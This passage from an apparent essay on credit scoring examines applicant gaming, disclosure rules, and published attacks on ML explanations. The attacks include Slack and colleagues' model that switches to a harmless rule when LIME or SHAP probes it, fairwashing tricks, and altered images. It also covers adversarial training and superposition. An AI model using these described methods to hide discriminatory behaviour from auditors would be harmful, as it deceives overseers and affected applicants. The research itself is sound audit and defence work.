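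The researchers first recorded how participants used their phones with no reward at stake. In other weeks, they paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text sent, to find out how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing calls were about 17 times as hard to manipulate as outgoing texts. The participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as the one at the 10th, the same ratio as between £10 and £4 in the made-up example.

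The method assumes that a person whose habit would otherwise be x can shift it by m at a cost of (c/2)m². If the rule pays w for each unit, the best shift is m = w/c. An ordinary regression chooses a weight w and a constant b to minimise the average of

(y − b − w × x)²

where y is the payment the person ought to get. The manipulation-aware version minimises the average of

(y − b − w × (x + w/c))²

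so it takes into account that a larger weight causes more manipulation. For income, the ordinary rule put a weight of −0.395 cents on each outgoing text, because high earners sent fewer of them. With an estimated c of 0.035, that should lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The manipulation-aware rule cut the weight to −0.107, for a drop of about three texts. It hardly changed the weight on outgoing calls, which are costly to fake.

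In the last stage, Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules. Some learned only what the app was meant to predict, while others also saw the weights and a calculator that turned their behaviour into a payment. When the aim was to look like a high earner, those who did not see the weights made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts than usual, which would have lowered their payment. Those who saw the weights made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These changes are in the directions the theory predicts, but none is more than 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the experiment is weak evidence of how disclosure affected any particular habit.

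The evidence on errors is better. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) in weekly payments, with the guesses about income, intelligence and overall phone activity combined:

| Rule | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from disclosure at no more than about 8% by comparing the disclosed manipulation-aware rule with the secret ordinary rule. That is the right comparison for a lender that now relies on secrecy. Disclosure raised the manipulation-aware rule's own error by 13%.

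These results call for caution, partly because the disclosed cells of the table rest on 252 and 216 weekly observations. The income score was also close to useless even before anyone gamed it, since three phone habits explained less than 2% of the variation in income. The average changes in calls and texts would have altered a payment under the ordinary income rule by only about 13 cents, far too little to explain the 63-cent rise in that rule's error. The rise must come from large differences between participants, or partly from chance.

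The experiment is still the closest thing to a test of the framework's δ and γ in a setting like lending. The procedure is information about the cost of manipulation, and the target model is a linear rule with three features. If the secret condition stands for ordinary cases and the disclosed condition for manipulated ones, δ is 3.80/4.00, or 0.95, and γ is 0.51/0.93, or about 0.55. The comparison is also fairer than one with a fixed sample of attacks, because participants responded to whichever rule they faced. By Dhurandhar and colleagues' standard, then, the information made the procedure interpretable and fairly robust.

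But it is unclear what anyone came to understand better. Both rules had three weights, and participants saw them through the same calculator. An analyst who wanted to know how phone use varies with income would learn less from the manipulation-aware rule than from the ordinary one, because the manipulation-aware method deliberately shrinks the weight on texts. Robustness therefore reduced interpretability here if the term means what a reader learns about borrowers, and left it unchanged if it means how easily someone can read the rule. Björkegren and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding, and ordinary lending data could not settle the question, because lenders record who repaid, not what applicants or loan officers understood.

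### Gaming, improvement and causes

Texting less does not make anyone richer, so every change of habit in the income task was gaming. In real lending, some changes are improvements. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania where one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account was to qualify for a bigger loan. Those savers were trying to influence a score, but they also ended up with savings. Whether they became safer borrowers depends on the effect of the savings, not on their motive.

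A lender can't find this out from past records, however many it has. In the earlier example, 89% of people with low card usage repaid, compared with 80% of those with higher usage. Two quite different explanations would produce the same figures:

- Debt payments strain people's budgets, so anyone who pays off debt becomes likelier to repay.
- Cautious people both borrow less and repay more, so paying off debt changes nothing about a person who isn't cautious.

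Suppose 1,000 refused applicants pay off debt to lower their usage. Under the first explanation, about 890 of them will repay, and under the second, about 800. A model trained on the old records would make the same predictions in both cases and get the same score on any test that used those records. To tell the cases apart, the lender needs causal knowledge, for instance from an experiment that helps randomly chosen borrowers pay off debt.

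In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe gaming as a special case of a wider gap between features and actions. A lender that tells someone to change a feature usually has one way of doing so in mind, but there may be others. They conclude that the only way to prevent gaming is to build the model from features that directly figure in the causes of the outcome.

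This condition is not quite enough. Even if debt causes missed payments, applicants can change their card usage without changing their debt. The lender therefore has to measure the cause in a way that applicants can't alter without changing the cause itself. A lender that only wants to limit the damage can use a weaker condition. The rule in Kenya used features that had no relevant causal effect, and reduced the harm by giving little weight to those that were easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues object to the strict approach because it treats every feature as either impossible or effortless to manipulate, when most can be manipulated with some difficulty.

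### What lenders have to tell a refused applicant

Lenders in the United States can't prevent gaming by withholding their reasons, because they must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of Regulation B, requires these to be the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant (its example is "age of automobile"). But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short. The bureau also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

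Lenders have some choice in how they select the reasons. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and also a comparison with all applicants. These can give different answers. Take the refused applicant from the opening section, with made-up averages for the two groups:

| | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
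|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +30 | +35 | +45 |
| Card usage | −30 | −20 | −31 |
| Late payments | −15 | −15 | −6 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on card usage when compared with people near the pass mark, but is slightly ahead on card usage and furthest behind on income when compared with everyone. A lender worried about people raising their credit limits could choose the comparison with everyone and never mention card usage, the feature the applicant could most easily change.

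The CFPB issued two circulars on these notices in 2022 and 2023, one of them about decisions based on complex algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the regulation itself.

Colorado will require more from 1 January. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection. But a list of data doesn't give applicants the reason for a refusal, because they could check every entry and still not know which one mattered.

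European law requires more explanation. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of a poor score from Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the score, and that trade secrecy is not an absolute defence. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires member states to give borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a high-risk decision.

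Bauer and colleagues report that a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, went further and ordered a credit bureau to disclose the weight of each item of data and what the score would have been without it. The made-up lender's refused applicant would have scored −45 without income, +15 without card usage and 0 without the late payment. Anyone who guessed that the score was a weighted sum could work out the formula from that one letter. Working out a more complex model would take many letters, but Bauer and colleagues point out that firms can't expect what they tell one customer to stay confidential for long.

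### How much detail to give

Advice to lower card usage is as useful to someone gaming the score as to someone paying off debt. To help only people who pay off debt, the lender has to name the action it wants and check that the applicant took it.

Some explanations unintentionally encourage gaming. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained decision trees on two credit datasets and generated counterfactuals for refused applicants. One applicant would have been accepted with more than £100 in savings, with no savings account, or with a savings account the lender didn't know about. The easiest way to follow this advice is to hide the account. Another applicant would have been classed as a good risk with at most 10 satisfactory accounts instead of 20. These counterfactuals were correct, and they would have helped the lender's analysts find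 rules that made no sense, but sending them to applicants would have shown them how to exploit those rules.

Methods for finding recourse also overlap with methods for finding attacks. In *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2019) adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack on neural networks to find the easiest series of steps that would get a refused applicant approved. The method found one for all 100 refused applicants tested in a German credit dataset and for 62 of 100 in a set of American mortgages. One plan began with raising the applicant's credit score by 17 points, which a person could try to do by paying down a card or by paying to be added to a stranger's account. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept that someone could use the method to game a lender, and suggest that the lender run it and keep the model private.

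Giving applicants only a few reasons is the usual compromise, and the case for it is reasonable. Barocas and colleagues list preventing gaming and protecting trade secrets among the reasons why firms like explanations that mention only a few features. The 23% increase in error in Kenya suggests that disclosing a rule designed without gaming in mind can make it less accurate. Participants there saw all the weights, however, so we can't tell from this result how much error a letter with three or four reasons would add.

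Withholding detail can hinder honest applicants without stopping the people a lender should worry about. The piggybacking companies appeared even though FICO's formula was secret. An honest applicant who is told only "length of residence" has no such adviser, and the Kenyan participants who had to guess the rule tended to move in the wrong direction. Partial disclosure also lets the lender choose which reasons to give. Barocas and colleagues warn that a firm may use this power in its own interest, which is the problem of the dishonest lender from the opening section. Giving applicants more explanations, and more varied ones, would limit that power but would eventually reveal the model.

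Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary between scoring companies and consumers that would produce the explanations. It could check that the reasons are true without publishing the formula, which would help against dishonest lenders. It would do less to prevent gaming, because a true and specific reason is just as useful to a gamer whoever provides it.

Secrecy also makes explanations less reliable as advice, which bears on whether robustness is a precondition for relying on them. Lenders that depend on secrecy usually retrain their models from time to time to catch up with new forms of gaming. Suppose the refused applicant hears that using 30% of their card limit would have been enough, and spends six months paying off £1,500 to get there. Meanwhile, other people reach 30% by raising their limits, more of them default than the lender expected, and the lender lowers the threshold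 to 20%. The applicant followed the advice but is refused again. The explanation was true when the lender sent it, and the applicant understood it correctly, but other people's gaming had made it useless as advice. A rule designed to withstand gaming would have needed less revision, so the advice would have been more likely to hold.

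## Experiments that attack explanations

Researchers have produced explanations that mislead from the start, unlike true advice, which can become useless when other people game the system. In some experiments, an outsider slightly alters an input to change the explanation without changing the prediction. In others, the owner of a model makes it discriminate against real applicants while its explanations look harmless.

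### Small changes to a picture

Baniecki and Biecek trace attacks on explanations to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017; conference version 2019). Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a neural network had classified correctly. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. A program altered each photograph in 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changed the attribution, and kept the version whose attribution had changed most while its label stayed the same. The attack worked against three attribution methods. For a picture of a trailer truck, it moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

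They also attacked a method that explains a prediction by listing the training images that most influenced it. Their network distinguished roses from sunflowers. After the attack, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to produce explanations chosen in advance. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until its explanation matched that of a picture of a cat. They attacked six attribution methods with 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

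This is possible because inputs with the same score form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, and that contour can bend sharply. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour, so a short step along a sharp bend changes the gradient's direction but not the score.

Suppose a lender rates each applicant's income and credit history out of 100 and uses the lower rating as the score. An applicant with 50 for income and 51 for history scores 50, and the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for history. An applicant with 51 for income and 50 for history also scores 50, but the gradient is now 0 for income and 1 for history. Gradients can change abruptly like this in many neural networks because they use a function called relu, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The lender's score can also be written with relu, since the lower of two ratings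 a and b is a − relu(a − b).

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the contour's sharpest curvature times the distance travelled along it. They therefore calculate explanations from a copy of the network with a smooth curve in place of relu. A setting, β, controls how closely the curve follows relu's corner. With a β of 1, the first applicant's attribution becomes 73% income and 27% history, and the second applicant's is the reverse. With a β of 0.1, the split is 52% to 48%, so the two applicants get almost the same explanation.

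In their tests, smoothing recovered the original explanations, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations did much less damage. But a smoothed explanation describes a slightly different model. Raising the first applicant's history rating from 51 to 52 doesn't change the real score, but the smoothed attribution gives history a share of up to 48%.

Explanations of vision–language models are vulnerable too. In a workshop paper, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Its heatmaps show how well each patch of a picture fits a word. They moved the heatmap for a bench onto the background by altering a limited number of pixels, while the model still predicted "bench". The model's probabilities changed by at most 0.004.

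Babadi and Karimipour's measurements show less dramatic changes than their pictures. They calculate overlap by dividing the number of patches highlighted both before and after the attack by the number highlighted at either time. Depending on the version of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the highlighted patches stayed the same, and 0.87 means that about 93% did, so the attack often changed little on Flickr30k.

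### Random noise is a weaker test

Many studies of robust explanations perturb the input at random, rather than attack it, and measure how much the explanation changes. How much weaker this test is than an attack depends on the number of inputs.

Suppose a model multiplies each of D inputs by 1/√D and adds the results. If every input moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total moves by about ε. An attacker who chooses each direction can move the total by ε√D. That is 1.7 times the effect of noise for three loan features, and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Ghorbani and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why larger inputs make attributions easier to attack, and they found the small CIFAR-10 images more robust than ImageNet photographs. In their one-layer example, all the scores change by the same proportion,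 so only a deeper network can alter the ranking. A noise test is therefore a poor guide to attacks on photographs, but may be less misleading for a short loan application.

Noise can also make an explanation look more fragile than it is. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted each colour value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the attribution map hardly changed. Low overlap after an attack therefore doesn't show that the attack did more than random noise would, unless researchers compare it with noise of the same size.

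Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured only noise. They tested six text classifiers on film reviews and news articles, 64,800 cases in all. To find the most important word in a text, they deleted each word in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. Then they disturbed the text and checked whether the top word was still the same. It changed in 47% of cases for two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four large language models. The result depended heavily on the kind of disturbance:

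| Disturbance | Top word changed, small models | Top word changed, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words at random | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Swapping in synonyms, or translating into German and back | about 3% | about 2% |

The large models have at least 56 times as many parameters as the small ones, and a different design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and design. The scoring method may also favor the large models. If a model is so confident that no single deletion affects it, every word has an importance of zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost word, so the first word could rank highest both before and after the disturbance, and the explanation would be stable without showing which words matter. They found that the difference persists when the predicted label doesn't change, but this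 doesn't rule out the problem.

Credit scoring has few tests of either kind. The usual attribution method there is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. In *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck propose measures of how stable SHAP's ranking of features is when the data change slightly. They conclude that good predictions alone don't make a model reliable. Their abstract gives no figures, and the data changes they describe are not attacks.

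In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a neural network that predicts credit defaults. The attack could change each feature by up to 0.05 standard deviations, which is £500 of income if the standard deviation of income is £10,000. It reduced the chance that the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter from 73.5% to 65.8%. Baviskar also reports that SHAP attributions drifted, often before the predictions got much worse, and suggests using the drift as an early warning.

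This is weak evidence. Baviskar is an independent author working alone, gives no numbers for the drift, and left a placeholder in one of the references. The attack was also designed to change predictions, so SHAP may have described the changed predictions correctly. The experiment does not show how well SHAP withstands an attack meant to change the explanation of a credit decision without changing the decision.

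### A discriminatory model that looks harmless

A dishonest lender can mislead SHAP and LIME without changing anyone's application. Both methods submit altered versions of an applicant's data to the model and record its outputs, and many of these versions describe people who could not exist. LIME may add random noise to every feature, so one late payment might become 1.37 late payments. SHAP replaces some features with values from a background sample, which could give a 19-year-old a credit card opened 25 years ago.

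Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by training a detector to distinguish real cases from altered ones. They then built a model e out of a discriminatory rule f and a harmless rule ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real applicants get the discriminatory rule, while most of the explainer's queries get the harmless one.

One test used a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The discriminatory rule depended only on gender, and the harmless one only on loan payments as a share of income. Similar tests used race instead of gender, with data from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, and data about crime in American communities. The table shows how often the attack removed gender or race from the top rank, and how often the version aimed at SHAP still made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

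| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | SHAP version agreed with the discriminatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The models built to mislead LIME gave the same output as the discriminatory rule every time. The German results come from 100 test applicants, so the first two percentages have standard errors of about three or four points.

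The attack on LIME needed a fairly accurate detector. The attack on SHAP began to work with a less accurate one, but needed a very accurate one to hide the discrimination completely. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor who uses both has some protection. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* remains a benchmark for defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025).

A lender may not even need a detector. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The bank adds tax as a feature and changes the score to

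0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so gender looks trivial in the gradient.

Anders and colleagues prove that this trick works in general. If the data vary in d of the D possible input directions, then for any model there is another model that gives the same output on all the data, but whose gradient nearly matches any target the owner chooses, with a mean squared error of at most d/D. This error is usually small because real data vary in far fewer directions than the inputs allow. In experiments with images, they trained networks whose explanations looked like the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

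Their defence is to remove the part of the explanation that points away from the data. The bank's explanation then gives 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, whichever of the two formulas the bank uses. Finding out which directions the data take is difficult, and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

Plots of a model's overall behaviour have the same weakness. A partial dependence plot shows how predictions vary with one feature, such as a driver's age. To draw it, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages. This creates impossible drivers, such as a 20-year-old who has held a licence for 30 years. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, manipulated such plots by altering the data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations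 in Machine Learning*, altered the model instead, so an auditor who checked the data would find nothing wrong.

Their model keeps its original predictions for realistic drivers and uses the impossible ones to correct the average. If a share s of the altered drivers is unrealistic, the predictions for the others average r, and the insurer wants the plot to show T, the model has to return

(T − (1 − s) × r) / s

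for the unrealistic drivers. Suppose realistic 20-year-olds average 0.20 claims a year, the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12, and 60% of the altered drivers are unrealistic. The model then returns (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.6, or about 0.07. If only 10% were unrealistic, it would have to return −0.6 claims, which would give the trick away. The attack therefore works best when the feature is closely tied to others, as age is to driving experience.

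Xin and colleagues used this method to flatten the plots for driver's age and vehicle value in French motor insurance data, and for age and race in COMPAS. They report that the models kept almost all their original predictions, although flattening a plot more required changing more predictions. The plots matter in practice because, under guidelines for American insurance regulators, insurers that set prices with tree-based models are expected to supply plots of this general kind.

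### Is the explanation wrong, or has the model changed?

An explanation that changes under attack may reflect a real change in how the model reaches its output. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own results. A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and the attack changes that input. The gradient is correct both before and after the attack, so they attribute the fragility to the network. Similarly, if a lender scores applicants by the lower of two ratings, one for income and one for credit history, the correct explanation differs between an applicant whose score is limited by income and one whose score is limited by credit history.

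None of the input attacks above rules out the possibility that the explanation changed because the model's computation changed. Dombrowski and colleagues kept all the class probabilities nearly constant, but a network can reach the same output in different ways. On ImageNet, the attack on CLIP also changed the model's internal summary of the picture. For two of the three versions, the cosine similarity between the summaries before and after was about 0.81, where 1 would mean the same direction. The heatmap shows how well each patch fits a word, and the attack changed that fit, so the heatmap may have been correct for the altered patches. Vadillo and colleagues note that some researchers instead blame a gap between predictions and explanations. An experimenter can't choose between these accounts without knowing why the model made its decision.

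Slack and colleagues knew the basis for the model's decisions because they had written the gender rule themselves. In the German test of LIME, which used unaltered applications, the model agreed with that rule for every held-out applicant. Yet LIME ranked loan payments first for 91% of these applicants. Its explanations of those decisions were false, which makes this the clearest experiment against the objection. The evidence from the SHAP test is weaker because the model departed from the gender rule for one in five German applicants, so SHAP may sometimes have been right to name another feature.

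The bank's tax trick is harder to classify. It doesn't change any decision about a real applicant, but the new formula contains large weights on income and tax, and the gradient reflects them accurately. The reader's mistake is to assume that income and tax can vary independently. Similarly, a manipulated partial dependence plot is a correct average of the model's outputs but a poor indication of how the insurer treats actual drivers.

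Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about whether to fix explanation methods or the models they explain. The answer seems to depend on the attack. A smoother model would help when a correct gradient differs greatly between two nearly identical pictures. But an explainer that queries the model about applicants who could not exist needs more realistic queries.

These results don't clearly support making robustness a component of interpretability. Explanations may stay faithful under the input attacks. In the German test, LIME gave unfaithful explanations, but most people already want explanations to be faithful. Robustness matters in that test because it would let an auditor rely on LIME when the lender is dishonest, which fits the view that robustness is a precondition.

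### When the lender and the applicant are opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations of single decisions can't hold a hostile provider to account. A bank has a reason to make its explanations hard to contest, and it has plenty of freedom to do so because it controls the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. For the refused applicant in the opening section, one correct attribution ranked the late payment first and another ranked it last. A bank could send whichever suited it without building a deceptive model.

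Bordt and colleagues then consider whether an outside examiner could solve the problem by testing explanations. At best, an examiner can usually check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. If the bank says that £15,000 more income would have led to approval, the examiner can submit that application and see whether it is approved. But a consistent explanation may still be the one that suits the bank. An examiner with enough access to test more thoroughly could test the decisions directly and would no longer need the explanations. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give the operator of an opaque model any discretion has to forbid the model and require an interpretable one.

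The experiments strongly support the claim that a model's owner can control its explanations. On the German dataset, direct testing would reveal the discrimination that LIME missed. An examiner could take a real application, change only the gender and submit it again. The altered application would usually describe a plausible person, so the detector would probably treat it as real, and the decision would flip.

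The argument that explanations become redundant is weaker when an applicant wants recourse. Direct tests can show that a bank discriminates, but not how someone could get a loan next year. A true counterfactual can show that, even if the bank picked it for its own convenience. The argument also applies only when the two sides are opponents. Developers debugging their own model could get the same explanation from LIME as applicants do, and they would have good reason to rely on it while the applicants would not.

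## Experiments on whether robust models are easier to interpret

A lender can also respond to attacks by training its model to resist them. Whether robustness should count as part of interpretability depends partly on whether this training also makes models easier to understand.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a neural network robust. It repeats three steps:

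1. Take a batch of training cases with their correct labels.
2. For each case, search for the small change that most increases the network's error.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered cases, keeping the original labels.

In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all cases of

max over r of loss(f(x + r), y)

where x is a case, y its label, f the network and r any change within a set limit. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It nudges every input in the direction that increases the error, trims the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. An attack on pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1 might take 40 steps of 0.01, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel.

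### Gradients that look like the picture

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared the gradients of image classifiers with and without adversarial training. The gradient measures how much each pixel affects the network's error. It looked like random noise in a standard network but traced the shape of the object in a robust one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, describes a related effect. Altering a picture until a standard network labels it "dog" produces a noisy version of the original, but the same procedure on a robust network produces something that looks like a dog.

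Researchers had claimed that these gradients mean something to people mostly because the gradients looked right. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had formally validated the claim, and called for experiments on human perception.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) did propose a number, in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measured how well a picture x lines up with its gradient g:

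alignment = |x · g| / length of g

For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x, the gradient is w, so the alignment is |w · x| divided by the length of w. That is also the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is how far an attacker has to move the picture. Alignment and robustness are the same quantity here, so we learn nothing about human understanding from finding that they rise together. The link is looser in a deep network, but the alignment score still doesn't measure whether anyone who sees the gradient can predict what the network will do.

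### Superposition as a possible common cause

More recently, researchers have looked for a cause inside the network. Researchers often treat a learned feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of neurons' activity. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

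Overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the others. Suppose a feature overlaps with 80 others by 0.1 each, and the network ignores any signal below 0.3. An ordinary input activates two of the 80 at full strength, which produces a false signal of 0.2 that the network ignores. An attacker who activates all 80 at a twentieth of full strength produces a false signal of 80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4, so the network responds to a feature that isn't in the input.

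Superposition could also make a network hard to interpret. If a neuron helps store several unrelated features, nobody can give it a simple label. Superposition would then explain both this difficulty and the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and reducing it should help with both.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the half of this theory that concerns attacks. Their toy models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct them. Such models store more features when each feature is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by training 30 models in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the models stored features in opposite pairs, an arrangement that reduces harmful interference.

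They then reversed the experiment by training the toy models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per hidden unit, and interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust models they compared as in the robust ones.

For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet against attacks of four sizes, including zero. No one can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. With 8, 16 or 32 entries allowed per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

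| | More superposition makes the model less robust | Robust training reduces superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models | Shown by experiment | Shown by experiment |
| ResNet18 | Not tested, since nobody can yet control its superposition | Supported by an indirect measure |

Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing besides reduced superposition that would make a layer's activity easier to reconstruct. But robust training may also make the activity vary in fewer ways, which would let an autoencoder reconstruct it more accurately even if the features had never overlapped.

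Attacks on the same network did activate extra features, as the theory predicts. In the last layer, a PGD attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351. A weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Robust networks that use more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. It should always do so if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability.

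They also start from sparse autoencoders, but count "effective features". Each dictionary entry gets a share p of the total activity, and the count is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p log p

Four entries with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one entry has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2, because the layer mostly carries one signal. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models where the true amount was known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

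Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of several designs and sizes against PGD attacks. On two-class tasks, robust training increased the number of effective features up to twofold. On ten-class tasks, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60%. Network size also mattered. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images, the number of features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers.

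Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it withstand attacks, while a network short of capacity has to drop features. This may reconcile their results with Gorton and Lewis's, whose ResNet18 had to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and so probably had little spare capacity. The toy experiments still show that superposition can make a model vulnerable. But a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, so reducing superposition can't be the only way to make a network robust.

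Neither study measured how well anyone understood the networks, and counting features is a doubtful substitute. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, cut the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest this happens because the network spreads each feature over several neurons as a backup. Such a network stores fewer features, but its individual neurons may be no easier to label. They also point out that if robust networks were more readable only because they were less complex, adversarial training should have reduced the number of features in every case.

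### Does a robust model just compute less?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the cases where features disappear. It builds on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Non-robust features predict well on clean data, but a small perturbation can erase or fake them. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model with 100 features, 30 of them strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard model kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

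The match is perfect, but the set-up makes that almost inevitable. The attacker can change an input by a tenth of its average size, or roughly 0.9 or more with these settings. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can easily fake any of them. Ignoring a weak feature also adds little squared error, at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. The four levels come from the range in which robust training consistently dropped more features. Elimadi excluded the extremes, where the two kinds of training behave more alike.

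Dropping weak features could make a model easier to read simply because fewer features remain. Suppose a lender must choose between a model that predicts repayment from one strong feature and a model that adds up 100 weak ones. Among people who will repay, the strong feature averages 1.5 and each weak one averages 0.2. Among people who won't, the averages are −1.5 and −0.2. All the features vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move every feature by 0.4 toward the wrong prediction.

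| Model | Correct on ordinary applicants | Correct under attack | Features to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 100 |
| Strong feature alone | 93.3% | 86.4% | 1 |

Adversarial training would favour the second model, which is far more robust and far easier to read. But a lender could get the same readability by asking for a one-feature model, without thinking about attackers. Either way, the lender loses 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on honest applicants. Tsipras and colleagues used a similar theoretical example to argue that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict.

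Researchers could test whether robustness makes models easier to understand, beyond the effect of simplicity, by comparing a robust model with a standard one that has the same accuracy or the same number of features. If people understood both equally well, simplicity would explain the gain. The wide networks in Bereska and colleagues' study would be good candidates for this test because they became more robust while using more features.

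### Training for both properties at once

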